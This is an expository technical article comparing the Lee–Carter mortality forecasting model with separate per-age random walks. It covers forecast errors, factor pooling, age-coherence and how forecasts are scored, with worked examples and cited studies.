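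The log death rates of people aged 70–74 are as closely correlated with those of infants as with those of people aged 65–69. The correlations between yearly changes are very different. The neighboring groups clearly share most of their shocks, but 0.16 and 0.19 are weak evidence of any relationship, because with 43 changes even unrelated series will often have a correlation of up to 0.3 in either direction.

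Four pairs from one country are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern looks more like the earlier example, where only neighboring ages were linked, than like a single shock that moves all ages together. A bad influenza season, for example, would raise death rates at 65–69 and 70–74 in the same year without necessarily affecting infants much. If this pattern is typical, one index may describe the long decline well but poorly describe how forecast errors at different ages are related.

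*Beware of Spurious Factors*, a blog post about the 2021 paper, recommends a similar comparison for whole sets of series, in which researchers extract factors separately from the original series and from their changes, and investigate further if the results disagree. They can also plot the factors next to the cosine waves that unrelated random walks produce. A resemblance suggests that the factors may be spurious, although a real factor that declines steadily would look much the same.

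Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, forecast each series from its own past values and extract the components from the forecast errors. This removes the trend without researchers having to decide what kind of trend each series has. In their simulations, errors from forecasts two years ahead work well with 50 years of data, and errors from forecasts one period ahead work well even with much shorter series.

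The method was developed for monthly economic data, but it also suits death rates. If separate models for each age make errors in the same direction in the same years, a common factor contains information that the separate models lack. For a random walk with drift, the one-year forecast errors are the yearly changes minus their average, so the last column of the table is already a small version of this test.

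### Variance explained and forecast error

Even a real factor that explains 95 percent of the variation may be too crude for forecasting. The percentage measures the fit's errors relative to all the movement in the data, most of which is the long-term trend. A forecaster needs to compare those errors with the errors that even a good forecast would make.

Bozik and Bell made this comparison for birth rates, using the ratio of the compression error to the one-year error of a separate model for each age. They left the war years 1942–1947 out of the calculation. Some of their results are:

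| Mother's age | One-year error of separate model | Ratio with 4 components | With 8 | With 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0132 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 25 | 0.0077 | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.0126 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 37 | 0.0195 | 1.28 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

With four components, the ratio is above 1 at 15 of the 32 ages in the table, and it is highest at age 25. The approximation error there is only about 1.3 percent, but birth rates at that age were so predictable from one year to the next that the separate model's typical error was 0.8 percent. With eight components, the ratio is below 0.7 at every age.

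A rough calculation suggests that a single component has the same problem with death rates. The US log death rate at ages 70–74 had a standard deviation of 0.158 over 1959–2002. If one component explained 93 percent of the variation at that age, the remaining errors would have a standard deviation of

0.158 × √0.07 ≈ 0.042

The compression error is about 2.6 times the typical yearly shock of 0.016. The typical size of the accumulated shocks grows with the square root of time, so they would take about seven years to become as large as this error. In a 50-year forecast, the compression error would matter much less. Starting the forecast from the observed death rates also removes the compression error present in the last year of data, but not any later change in it.

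The 93 percent is also a total for all ages, and it gives more weight to ages whose log death rates varied more. Because infant mortality fell so much, the squared deviations of the infant log death rate add up to about eight times those at ages 70–74. One component can therefore explain most of the variation in the table and still fit badly at 70–74, where far more people die.

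## What is gained by forecasting a factor instead of each age?

A separate model for each age uses only that age's data, so an unusually high or low rate can distort both the starting point and the trend of its forecast. A factor forecast estimates both from all ages together, and much of the chance variation cancels out. In the worked example below, this reduces the typical error 20 years ahead by about a tenth in a large country and by more than a third in a small population. The gain depends on every age following the shared pattern. In the large country, a separate model is more accurate for an age that departs from the pattern by 5 percent.

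### The error of each forecast

Suppose that the Lee–Carter model is true, and that the age sensitivity b is known and equal at all A ages. Each log death rate is then an average level, plus a common part c (the mortality index multiplied by b), plus age-specific noise e:

y(x,t) = a_x + c(t) + e(x,t)

The common part is a random walk with drift whose yearly shocks have a standard deviation of s. The noise has a standard deviation of v and is unrelated across ages and years. The data cover T years, and the forecast is for h years after the last of them.

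The per-age random walk with drift gives the forecast

y(x,T) + h·[y(x,T) − y(x,1)]/(T − 1)

Future common shocks add s²h to the variance of its error, and past common shocks, which distort the estimated drift, add s²h²/(T−1). The noise in the target year adds v². The rest comes from the noise in the first and last years of data, because the forecast treats those two observations as exact. The last one counts 1 + h/(T−1) times, since it affects both the starting point and the drift, and the first counts h/(T−1) times. The total is

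s²(h + h²/(T−1)) + v² + v²[(1 + h/(T−1))² + (h/(T−1))²]

The factor forecast takes its starting point and drift from the average of all ages. Averaging doesn't reduce the common shocks, which are the same at every age, and it can't remove the noise in the target year. But the average of A unrelated noise terms has a variance of only v²/A, so the last term becomes

v²[(1 + h/(T−1))² + (h/(T−1))²]/A

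(This treats the average age profile as known. Estimating it adds about v²/T, which makes almost no difference here.)

This example uses 21 ages, 50 years of data, a forecast 20 years ahead and s = 0.015. Chance alone produces noise of 0.03 in an age group with about 1,100 deaths a year, and noise of 0.15 in one with about 44.

| | v = 0.03 | v = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from common shocks | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
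| Variance from noise in the target year | 0.0009 | 0.0225 |
| Variance from past noise, per-age forecast | 0.0019 | 0.0484 |
| Variance from past noise, factor forecast | 0.0001 | 0.0023 |
| **RMSE, per-age forecast** | 0.096 | 0.278 |
| **RMSE, factor forecast** | 0.086 | 0.176 |

The factor forecast removes nearly all the past noise in both cases. When v = 0.03, there is little noise to remove, and most of the error comes from common shocks that neither method can predict.

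### How far the assumptions matter

The comparison is somewhat unfair to separate models, because a forecaster can average out noise over years as well as over ages. If each per-age forecast replaces its first and last observations with the averages of the first five and last five years, the RMSE falls from 0.278 to 0.201 in the small population and from 0.096 to 0.091 in the large one. These reductions equal about three quarters and half of the factor's advantage, respectively.

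The benefit varies by age because real age groups differ in their sensitivity to the index, b_x. If the noise is the same size at every age, the share of past noise that remains in the factor forecast is b_x² divided by the sum of the squared b values. In the earlier example with three age groups, this share is 10 percent at ages 70–74 but 78 percent for infants, because infants have a large b and any error in the index therefore has a large effect on their forecast.

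Forecasters also have to estimate b. When the index falls steadily, the error in this estimate adds roughly 0.19v² to the variance 20 years ahead, more than the past noise left in the factor forecast. In the small population, it raises the RMSE from 0.176 to about 0.19.

The assumption that noise is unrelated between ages also matters. It holds for chance variation in the number of deaths, but not for shocks that neighboring ages share. If the noise has a correlation of 0.8 between neighboring age groups, and the correlation is multiplied by 0.8 with each further step, averaging 21 groups reduces the noise no more than averaging three groups with unrelated noise would.

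Economic data have the same problem. *Finite sample performance of small versus large scale dynamic factor models* found in simulations that small factor models forecast better than large ones when series of the same type had highly correlated noise, or when the noise was very persistent. With 147 US economic indicators, a model that used one representative series from each of 13 categories forecast at least as well as a large-scale model. By the same reasoning, splitting 21 age groups into 111 single years of age may add much less information than you would expect from the number of series.

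### When an age does not follow the pattern

Suppose the log death rate at one age was 0.05 above the factor model's fitted rate at the start and end of the data and below it in between, and the 0.05 gap persists after the data end. This does not affect the separate model for that age. The factor forecast is too low by 0.05, which adds 0.0025 to its mean squared error. With v = 0.03, its RMSE rises from 0.086 to 0.099, making it less accurate than the per-age forecast.

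The two methods break even at a misfit of about 0.043. One component left roughly 0.042 unexplained at ages 70–74 in the United States, by the earlier estimate, though part of that is noise rather than lasting misfit. With v = 0.15, the misfit would have to reach 0.21 to cancel the gain. An error in the trend has the same effect. If the factor model makes the death rate at one age fall too slowly by 0.2 percentage points a year, the forecast is off by 0.04 after 20 years.

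Girosi and King compare Lee–Carter with a separate random walk for each age. When the Lee–Carter model is true, both methods estimate the drift at each age correctly on average, and they expect Lee–Carter to be more precise. When death rates follow separate random walks whose shocks don't fit the pattern Lee–Carter assumes, the per-age estimates are still right on average but Lee–Carter's generally aren't. In their example with two age groups, one has shocks 20 times as large as the other's. The first component includes the large shocks as if they were part of the trend, so the forecast goes in the wrong direction. Girosi and King therefore prefer Lee–Carter to the random walk only when there is good reason to trust its assumptions.

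Correcting the jump-off error removes a lasting misfit but brings in the noise of the last year's rate. The correction adds v²(1 − 1/A) to the variance at every horizon, so one year ahead it cancels 96 percent of the noise reduction, and 20 years ahead a little under half. Averaging the gap over several recent years reduces this cost. The RMSEs 20 years ahead are:

| Forecast | v = 0.03, no misfit | v = 0.03, misfit of 0.05 | v = 0.15, no misfit | v = 0.15, misfit of 0.05 |
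|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per age, from the last observation | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| Per age, with five-year averages | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| Factor, from the fitted rate | 0.086 | 0.099 | 0.176 | 0.183 |
| Factor, from the last observed rate | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.229 | 0.229 |
| Factor, corrected by the average gap over five years | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.188 | 0.188 |

The five-year correction has almost no downside in the large country and protects against misfit. In the small population, starting the forecast from a single year's observed rates is a bad idea even when the fitted rate is off by 5 percent. None of these corrections helps if the gap between fitted and observed rates keeps growing after the forecast begins.

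### One model to choose, and a consistent set of rates

The factor method also saves work. In *Forecasting Age Distribution Curves*, McElroy and Bell needed to forecast legal immigration to the United States by single year of age for 16 groups of immigrants, or about 1,600 series, from 31 years of data. In their example group, one component accounted for 92 percent of the variation in 100 transformed series, leaving one time series to model instead of 100. A second component would have raised the share only to 95 percent. A forecaster can plot one series, look at its unusual years and compare several models for it, but doing this for 1,600 series is hardly practical.

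A single factor also keeps death rates at different ages in proportion for a while. At adult ages, the log death rates of neighboring five-year groups differ by about 0.43. With v = 0.15, past noise alone gives the difference between two per-age forecasts an error of 0.31 after 20 years, so in about one pair in twelve the younger group would have the higher forecast death rate. A factor forecast with equal b values keeps the difference from the average age profile.

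With unequal b values, the forecasts for different ages can still cross eventually. In Girosi and King's Lee–Carter forecasts for New Zealand men to 2060, 20-year-olds end up with a higher death rate than 40-year-olds. McElroy and Bell had a similar problem when they forecast the age distribution of immigrants 50 years ahead. The peaks became too high and narrow and moved to older ages, and small irregularities in the original curves grew into large spikes. They smoothed the age pattern to remove the spikes, but kept a sudden drop at age 22, which was real because few people over 21 can immigrate as dependents. They also limited the component's long-run trend.

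### Intervals for life expectancy

The single index also provides the interval for life expectancy that separate models lack. A forecaster can simulate a few thousand future paths of the index and get complete life tables from each one, so the same simulation also gives intervals for the number of pensioners or the cost of annuities.

Without a joint model, a forecaster can underestimate the error in the average log death rate over all 21 ages, a rough substitute for life expectancy. With v = 0.03, the per-age forecasts have an RMSE of 0.096. If the forecaster treats their errors as unrelated, the error of the average appears to be 0.096/√21, or 0.021. The true figure is 0.080 because the common shocks don't cancel, so the interval would be about a quarter as wide as it should be.

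Simulating only the index causes the opposite problem at individual ages. It gives a standard deviation of 0.080 for every age, whereas the actual error of the factor forecast is 0.086 with v = 0.03 and 0.176 with v = 0.15. In a small population, the intervals for single ages would be less than half as wide as they should be, even if the Lee–Carter model were true. Adding simulated noise at each age fixes this and hardly changes the interval for the average, where most of the noise cancels.

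### Factors in economic forecasting

Economists use factors for the same reason. Stock and Watson (2002), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, describe the purpose as "averaging away idiosyncratic variation in the individual series". They extracted factors from up to 215 monthly US series and used them to forecast eight measures of economic activity and prices, in a test that used only earlier data for each forecast from 1970 to 1998. These are some of their results 12 months ahead, with the mean squared error given as a multiple of that of an autoregression, which uses only the series' own past:

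| Forecast based on | Industrial production | Consumer price inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Own past | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One factor | 1.03 | 1.60 |
| Two factors | 0.55 | 1.56 |
| Own past and one factor | 1.06 | 0.64 |
| Own past and two factors | 0.63 | 0.67 |

A factor's share of the variance is a poor guide to its value in forecasting. For industrial production, just two factors cut the squared error nearly in half, and adding past values of industrial production gave no further improvement. The first factor alone was useless, although it explained more of the variation in the data than the second (14 percent versus 9 percent) and was closely related to output and employment.

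For inflation, the factors alone forecast much worse than the autoregression, but one factor combined with past inflation forecast much better. A basic Lee–Carter forecast resembles the factors-only version, because the recent death rate at a particular age affects it only through the index. The jump-off correction puts some of this information back. Similarly, Leroux, Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2017), in *Forecasting economic activity in data-rich environment*, later found that combinations of forecasts and methods using many series were best for real economic activity, but a simple single-series model stood out for inflation.

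Stock and Watson's theoretical paper *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors* (2002) proves that as the numbers of series and years both grow, the noise in the estimated factors disappears and the forecasts become as good as if the true factors were known. The result still holds if the noise in the series is weakly correlated between them and the sensitivities of individual series to the factors drift a little, provided that many of them don't shift together. In simulations with 100 periods, 250 series and five factors, closeness to the ideal forecast (where 1 is a perfect match) fell from 0.96 to 0.84 when the noise was highly persistent.

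These results don't carry over directly to mortality. They assume factors without a random-walk trend, but Lee and Carter's index is a random walk. Stock and Watson met this assumption by first converting most of their series to changes. A mortality table also has only about 21 partly overlapping series, and medical progress can shift the sensitivities of many ages together. Peña and Poncela (2000) analyzed trending factors in *Forecasting with Nonstationary Dynamic Factor Models*. They showed that a factor model in effect pools the series, pulling each forecast toward the others, and that with one factor the gain over separate models can be substantial.

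### Using components without discarding the separate forecasts

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between the two methods. Yang, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Forecast Linear Augmented Projection (FLAP)*, keep the forecast of every series and use components to adjust it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Calculate components, such as principal components, as weighted sums of the original series.
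2. Forecast all the original series and all the components, with any method.
3. Adjust the forecasts so that each component again equals the weighted sum of its series.

In the third step, less reliable forecasts change more. If z is the list of all the forecasts, W holds the variances and covariances of their errors, and Cz is the mismatch between the component forecasts and the weighted sums, the adjusted forecasts are

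z − WC′(CWC′)⁻¹Cz

Suppose that separate forecasts for two ages give declines of 0.30 and 0.10 in the log death rate. Their average is 0.20, but a forecast of the average series itself gives a decline of 0.14. If the errors in all three forecasts are unrelated and equally large, adjusting the forecasts to agree gives declines of 0.28 and 0.08, with an average of 0.18. The two ages still differ by 0.20, whereas a one-factor model with equal b values would have given both the same decline.

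Yang and colleagues prove that if the original forecasts are right on average and W is known, neither the adjustment nor adding more components can increase the error variance of any series. But a component only helps if its forecast contains information that the original forecasts lack. If a forecaster uses a random walk with drift for every age and every component, the method changes nothing, because the forecast of an average is exactly the average of the forecasts. Lee–Carter forecasts differ from these only because the model forecasts one component with the random walk and holds the others at zero.

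In practice, forecasters must estimate W. With 21 ages and one component, it contains 253 variances and covariances, and each further component adds more than 20. Yang and colleagues limit the problem by shrinking the estimated correlations toward zero, but they tested this on far more data than a mortality table contains. For monthly tourism in 77 Australian regions, even one or two principal components improved the forecasts significantly. For 122 US economic series, using only a few components made forecasts 6 and 12 months ahead worse, and the forecasts improved only when more were added. In the same US data, separate models for each series had lower average errors than a factor model at horizons of 1, 6 and 12 months. Stock and Watson's factors, however, had done well on selected measures of economic activity.

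The method also gave no improvement in a simulation where the original forecasts came from the correct joint model. Its gains elsewhere seem to come mainly from compensating for wrong models, which are usual with death rates.

Yang and colleagues left open which components are best. Li, Hu and Kang (2026), in *REGAIN*, choose them by how much they reduce the error of the final, adjusted forecasts in a test period. A component that varies a lot or is easy to forecast may contribute little, because its errors repeat those of the original series. A component that is harder to forecast can be more useful if its errors are different. In tests on Beijing air pollution and Australian tourism, components chosen this way could improve the forecasts, most of all when they captured uncertainty that the original series did not. For death rates, this would mean judging a second or third component by its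 effect on the forecasts at each age, even if it explains only a few percent of the past variation.

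## Is Lee–Carter more than a straight line for each age?

As most forecasters use it, the Lee–Carter method produces a straight line for the log death rate at each age, and fitting a separate line to each age gives similar rates. The two approaches differ mainly in their forecast errors. Lee–Carter allows only two kinds of shock, one that moves all ages in fixed proportions and one that is unrelated between ages, which fits real death rates poorly. Over long periods, straight lines with different slopes also distort the age profile, whichever method produces them.

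### Nearly the same lines

McNown argued in his 1992 comment that the index k was an unnecessary complication. The forecast of k changes by the same amount d every year, so the log death rate at age x changes by b_x·d each year, and each death rate declines by its own constant percentage. He concluded that projecting each rate at its own historical pace would give identical forecasts.

The example with three age groups shows how close the two methods are. The separate lines run through the observed log death rates of 1960 and 2000:

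| Age | Change per decade, separate line | Change per decade, Lee–Carter | 2010 forecast, separate line | 2010 forecast, Lee–Carter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.330 | −0.324 | −5.27 | −5.25 |
| 40–44 | −0.109 | −0.126 | −6.15 | −6.20 |
| 70–74 | −0.117 | −0.117 | −3.65 | −3.64 |

The largest gap, at ages 40–44, is about 5 percent of the death rate. Two thirds of it is jump-off error. The rest arises because Lee–Carter estimates b from all five years of data, which makes the line for this group slightly steeper.

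*Deterministic and stochastic trends in the Lee-Carter mortality model* (Callot, Haldrup and Kallestrup Lamb, 2014) compared Lee–Carter's slopes with those of separate lines fitted by regression for each age, using data for men and women in the United States, Japan and France over 1950–2010. The two sets of slopes were almost the same except for people in their twenties and in middle age.

Small differences in slope matter more in a long forecast. Lee and Carter answered McNown by extending separate lines through the US death rates of 1933 and 1987 as far as 2065. Depending on age, the results ranged from 65 percent above their own forecast to 11 percent below it. At ages 30–34 they had forecast 0.18 deaths per 1,000 person-years, and the separate line gave 0.30. A regression line through all the years gave 0.225. The comparison is not exact, because they had estimated the drift of the index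 from 1900–1989. But a different drift would have moved the forecasts for every age in the same direction, so it cannot by itself explain why the separate lines were higher at some ages and lower at others.

So "identical" was too strong, although a difference of only about 0.6 percentage points in the yearly decline produces a gap of 65 percent after 78 years.

Both methods also depend heavily on the first and last years of data. *Estimating the term structure of mortality* (Hári, De Waegenaere and colleagues, 2008) gives an example from the Netherlands, where deaths peaked in 1945 after the famine known as the Hunger Winter. For men aged 50–54, a line from 1850 to 1945 has a slope of −0.0028 a year. Ending the data in 1946 changes the slope to −0.0109. Over 50 years, the first slope lowers the death rate by 13 percent and the second by 42 percent. Lee–Carter's averaging across ages does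 little to reduce this sensitivity because the famine affected every age. Hári and colleagues instead let the drift vary from year to year around a long-run value. In one version of their model, the estimate of that value changed only from −0.0039 to −0.0047.

### Two kinds of shock

Girosi and King derived the full relationship between the two methods, including the errors. They start from Lee and Carter's two equations:

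log m(x,t) = a_x + b_x·k(t) + e(x,t)

k(t) = k(t−1) + d + u(t)

Here u(t) is the random shock to the index. Subtracting last year's log death rate from this year's removes a_x and leaves

log m(x,t) = log m(x,t−1) + b_x·d + [b_x·u(t) + e(x,t) − e(x,t−1)]

This is a random walk with drift for every age. The drift is b_x·d, and the terms in brackets are the shock.

In a general random walk for all ages jointly, the shocks can have any variances and correlations. Lee–Carter restricts them. Suppose u has a variance of s², and the noise e has a variance of v² at every age. The covariance between the shocks at ages x and z is then

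s²·b_x·b_z, plus 2v² if x and z are the same age

The b values also determine the drifts. If D_x is the drift at age x, the first term equals (s²/d²)·D_x·D_z. So with 21 age groups, the drifts and two more numbers, s/d and v, determine all 231 variances and covariances.

The restriction means that if the death rate at one age has fallen twice as fast as at another, shocks common to all ages must also affect it twice as much. Girosi and King suggest this might hold because some ages are more susceptible to change of any kind. But a bad influenza winter is most dangerous for the very old, whose death rates have fallen slowly.

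The US data for 1959–2002 don't fit the restriction well:

| Age | Average yearly fall in log death rate | Standard deviation of yearly shocks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0316 | 0.022 | 0.7 |
| 30–34 | 0.0087 | 0.037 | 4.3 |
| 70–74 | 0.0113 | 0.016 | 1.4 |

If all shocks came from the index, the ratio would be the same at every age. Age-specific noise could explain some of the differences, but not the 0.84 correlation between yearly changes at 65–69 and 70–74. In a Lee–Carter model only the common shock can link two ages, so it would have to account for about 84 percent of the shock variance at 70–74, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.015 there. Infant death rates fell 2.8 times as fast as those at 70–74, so the common shock for infants would have a standard deviation of 0.041, nearly twice that of infant shocks from all sources.

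Hári and colleagues estimated the drifts separately from the common shocks, using data on Dutch men from 1850 to 2003. Death rates fell fastest at ages 1–4, but the common shocks were largest at ages 20–29, where they were nearly twice as large as at 1–4. The 1918 influenza and the Second World War probably explain part of this pattern. A model with two kinds of common shock, one mainly for people over 50 and one for younger people, fitted significantly better than a model with one kind.

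Callot and colleagues tested the restriction by giving each age two coefficients, one for a straight-line trend and one for the index's movements around it. The straight lines alone explained 90 to 96 percent of the variation in log death rates. The standard Lee–Carter model explained 24 to 59 percent of the movement around its trend, compared with 52 to 93 percent for the two-coefficient version. An extra coefficient for each age was bound to improve the fit, and they did not test whether it improved forecasts. Still, the movements had a very different age pattern from the trends, and under the Lee–Carter model the two patterns should match.

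### Intervals for a single age

The restriction can make forecast intervals at some ages much too narrow. Suppose the index's shocks are 1.4 times its drift, the ratio found at ages 70–74. At ages 30–34, the index then produces yearly shocks of about 0.012, a third the size of the actual ones. Ten years ahead, an interval of two standard deviations extends about 8 percent either side of the forecast, while a separate random walk for that age group gives an interval from 21 percent below to 26 percent above. For infants, the index would produce shocks twice as large as the actual ones, making the interval too wide.

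Adding the noise term e widens the intervals by the same amount at every horizon, because the noise in one year does not carry over to the next. Some age-specific shocks do persist, as in the AIDS epidemic, but a Lee–Carter model does not include lasting shocks that mainly affect one part of the age range.

A separate random walk can make the opposite mistake. Hári and colleagues point out that Girosi and King ignore the minus sign on last year's noise in the bracketed shock. Because of that sign, when the yearly shocks are added up over h years, all the noise terms cancel except the first and the last. The noise then adds 2v² to the variance at any horizon, whereas an ordinary random walk counts it as 2v²h.

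This matters a great deal if Lee–Carter is true. With common shocks of 0.015 a year and noise of 0.03, as in the large country of the earlier example, the two variances after 20 years are

- Lee–Carter: 20 × 0.015² + 2 × 0.03² = 0.0063
- ordinary random walk: 20 × (0.015² + 2 × 0.03²) = 0.0405

The random walk's interval is about two and a half times as wide as it should be.

Real death rates lie between these cases, and their position depends on age. In the Dutch data, about two thirds of an unexpected change reversed the next year at ages 85 and over, about half at ages 50–54, and almost none at ages 1–4, although the estimate for young children is very uncertain.

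Regression lines tend to have the unrealistic margins of error that Bell warned about. When Lee and Carter fitted a regression line to the death rates at ages 30–34, its 95 percent interval for 2065 was 0.16 to 0.31 deaths per 1,000, about half as wide as the interval of 0.09 to 0.36 from their own model.

### When the component misses the trend

In Girosi and King's example of bias with two age groups, each year's pair of log death rates is a point on a plane. The points move along a line set by the two groups' drifts, with random deviations. The first principal component lies close to that line if the deviations are equally large for both groups, but if one group's deviations are 20 times as large as the other's, the component follows those deviations instead.

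To show this algebraically, they estimate the component from yearly changes. On average, it is then the main direction of the matrix

C = D·D′ + Σ

where D is the list of drifts and Σ holds the variances and covariances of the shocks. The main direction is the same as D if the shocks are unrelated and equally large at all ages, or if their own main direction happens to be D. Otherwise Lee–Carter's estimates of the drifts are generally biased.

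The US figures for infants and people aged 30–34 show how serious this could be. If the two groups' shocks are unrelated, the main direction of C implies yearly declines of 2.1 percent for infants and 2.0 percent at 30–34, whereas the true drifts are declines of 3.2 and 0.9 percent.

But Girosi and King used yearly changes only to simplify the algebra. Lee and Carter extract the component from the log death rates themselves, where the trend dominates. Over T years the variation due to the trend grows with T² and the variation due to accumulated shocks only with T. The relevant matrix is then approximately proportional to

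D·D′ + (2/T)·Σ

With 43 years of data, the shocks have less than 5 percent of their previous weight. The estimated declines become 3.15 percent for infants (the true figure is 3.16) and 0.90 percent at ages 30–34 (the true figure is 0.87), so after 20 years the forecast for the older group is off by less than 1 percent.

The average bias is therefore probably small for death rates from all causes over several decades. Larger bias is more likely for short series and for causes of death without a clear trend. A single history can also give a worse result than the average, because a persistent shock such as the AIDS epidemic affects the estimated b of the ages involved.

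### Long forecasts and the age profile

In the United States, the death rate at ages 15–19 was 1.9 times the rate at 5–9 in 1959 and 4.5 times in 2002. If both log death rates continue in straight lines, the ratio reaches 12 in 2052 and 34 in 2102.

McNown noticed something similar in the original forecast, where the projected profiles for 2030 and 2065 were flat from ages 1 to 14 and then rose very steeply to the accident hump. Alho traced the steep rise to a poor fit at ages 15–20, which the extrapolation had magnified.

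Girosi and King prove that this happens eventually in any forecast made of straight lines with different slopes. They measure roughness as the average squared difference between the log death rates of neighboring age groups. Suppose that two neighbors differ by g at the start of the forecast, and that their slopes differ by r. After h years they differ by g + r·h, so the roughness of the whole profile is

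average of (g + r·h)² = average of g² + 2h × average of g·r + h² × average of r²

Unless all the slopes are equal, the average of r² is positive, so the roughness follows a U-shaped curve over time. It may fall at first if the lines are converging, but after its lowest point it rises forever. For Hungarian men, the lowest point comes in about 2040.

Extending the lines far enough into the past also makes the profile rougher, which forms the other arm of the U. Girosi and King conclude that the method causes the growing roughness, not any trend in the data.

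Other definitions of smoothness give the same result. In a Lee–Carter forecast, the deviation from the average age profile is b_x·k at each age, so any measure based on squared differences between these deviations equals k² times a constant. This includes measures unaffected by a steady tilt of the whole profile. For the same reason, a Lee–Carter forecast cannot converge to a standard age profile, even if the forecaster expects mortality to approach one.

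In the forecasts for New Zealand men mentioned earlier, the lines for different ages fan out, and those for 20- and 40-year-olds cross. Girosi and King note that such reversals depend on the data, whereas the increase in roughness does not. They also found implausible forecasts for single causes of death. In the United Kingdom, for example, deaths from cervical cancer rise with age, but the forecasts lose this pattern. The forecasts for deaths of Portuguese men in transport accidents were a rare exception, because the lines happened to be nearly parallel.

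Separate random walks have the same problem. Demographers now call forecasts "age-coherent" if death rates at different ages do not diverge in the long run. Gao and Shi (2021) say in *Age-coherent extensions of the Lee–Carter model* that the Lee–Carter model and almost all its extensions lack this property. They add it by making the differences between ages in the speed of decline fade over time. Otherwise, even forecasts for adjacent ages can drift apart without limit, according to *Forecasting mortality rates with a coherent ensemble averaging approach*.

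The proof does not show when the forecasts become unusable. Some divergence is real, as the ratio between the death rates of US teenagers and children more than doubled within the data. Girosi and King accept that the method may be adequate for some purposes over short periods. The problem is more serious for a pension system that forecasts 75 years ahead, or for a government that uses the forecasts to divide health spending between age groups.

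### The case for keeping the index

Lee and Carter replied to McNown that a straight-line decline in k is not part of their model. If k levels off instead, the age profile stops becoming rougher. McElroy and Bell limited the trend in their immigration forecasts by weakening it gradually, because stopping it at a fixed limit would have looked odd around that point.

A level index also means that death rates stop falling at every age. *Stochastic frailty models for modeling and forecasting mortality* (2021) reports that improvements have instead sped up in several countries, particularly at older ages, so Lee–Carter forecasts have often underestimated the decline in old-age mortality. Fitting the model to recent years captures the faster decline but not any further acceleration. The choice of time-series model also affects the width of the intervals, which *Multi-dimensional Mortality (MDMx)*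 (2026) lists among the method's persistent difficulties. Whatever path the index takes, the changes at different ages remain in fixed proportions.

The restriction on the shocks also has a practical advantage, because 43 yearly changes are too few to estimate 231 variances and covariances well. Girosi and King describe the restriction as a very strong prior assumption about their values, which helps if it is roughly right.

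How much this matters depends on the forecast. For the death rate at one age, the separate random walk is simpler, and Girosi and King cite Bell's finding that Lee–Carter was no more accurate in short-term US forecasts. McNown suggested getting an interval for life expectancy by simulating from the separate forecasts, but Lee and Carter pointed out that this still requires the covariances between the errors in those forecasts.

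## How should forecasts of death rates be scored?

The right score depends on what the forecast is for, and the choice of score can change which method ranks first. *Point and interval forecasts of mortality rates and life expectancy* (Shang, Booth and Hyndman, 2011) compared Lee–Carter with and without its adjustment to the total number of deaths. The adjustment made forecasts of log death rates worse but forecasts of life expectancy better.

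### Rolling-origin tests

A model that fits past data well can still forecast badly. At ages 70–74, the US log death rate was −3.134 in 1970, −3.210 in 1975, −3.304 in 1980 and −3.341 in 1985. A cubic curve passes exactly through all four points, while a straight line from the first to the last misses the 1980 death rate by 3 percent. Extended to 1990, the curve gives 39.0 deaths per 1,000 person-years and the line gives 33.0, compared with an actual rate of 32.4.

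The cubic has one parameter for every observation, so it fits the random variation in those four years as well as the trend. Adding principal components creates the same problem. Each extra component improves the fit, and 21 components fit 21 age groups perfectly, whether or not they improve the forecast.

A rolling-origin test instead fits the model to data up to some past year, forecasts the years that followed and records the errors. It then adds one more year of data and repeats. *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates* starts with data up to 1979. For the United States, this produces 276 forecasts for each age group: 23 one year ahead, 22 two years ahead, and so on down to one 23 years ahead.

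Forecasts from successive years overlap, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate forecasts. Ten-year forecasts made from 1979 and 1980 share nine of their ten years, and 23 years contain only two separate ten-year periods. Still, testing from several origins is much better than testing from one. Shang and colleagues found that ten-year forecasts from data ending in about 1980–84 tended to be more accurate than those made earlier or later, so a test from 1982 alone would have overstated accuracy.

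Hindsight can also enter a test through the design of the model. Some of the methods that Shang and colleagues tested use only data from 1950 onward. Lee and Miller adopted that starting year in 2001, after seeing that the age pattern in how death rates fell was different in 1950–1995 than before 1950. The test forecasts begin in 1975, when a forecaster would have had much less reason to choose 1950.

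### Raw rates or logarithms

RMSE on raw death rates mostly measures errors at the oldest ages. If a forecast for the United States in 2002 were 10 percent too high in all 21 age groups, ages 85 and over would account for 94 percent of the squared error, and ages 95 and over alone for 61 percent. Doubling the forecast death rate at ages 5–9 would have almost no effect on the score.

In this example, each of the 21 groups contributes equally to the squared error on a log scale, however many people die at those ages. For raw rates, the Social Security working paper suggests a compromise of giving less weight to age groups whose rates vary more, although it weights all groups equally in its own results. Someone who needs the number of deaths would naturally weight each age by the number of people at that age.

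Shang and colleagues' results show how much this matters. They used data for 14 countries and made forecasts one year ahead for 1975–2004. These are the average absolute errors for the two versions of Lee–Carter:

| | Log death rates, men | Log death rates, women | Life expectancy, men (years) | Life expectancy, women (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without adjustment | 0.185 | 0.192 | 1.26 | 1.48 |
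| With adjustment | 0.326 | 0.426 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

The adjustment gives more weight to the older ages, where most deaths occur, and can make the fit much worse at young ages. The log score weights all 90 ages equally, so the errors at young ages dominate it. Life expectancy depends more on the older ages, at least when few people die young.

Averaging across countries involves a similar choice. For women's life expectancy, Shang and colleagues found that one method had the smallest error when they weighted countries by population, and another did when they counted countries equally. Much of the difference came from Iceland, where the population is very small and the forecast errors were very large.

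### Life expectancy and dependency ratios

Life expectancy combines all the death rates into one number that is easy to understand, but errors at different ages can cancel. For example, if a forecast of the US death rates of 2002 were 14 percent too low at every age from 20 to 64 and 10 percent too high at every age from 65 on, the first error would add about 0.6 years to life expectancy and the second would remove about as much. The forecast of life expectancy would then be right to within 0.02 years.

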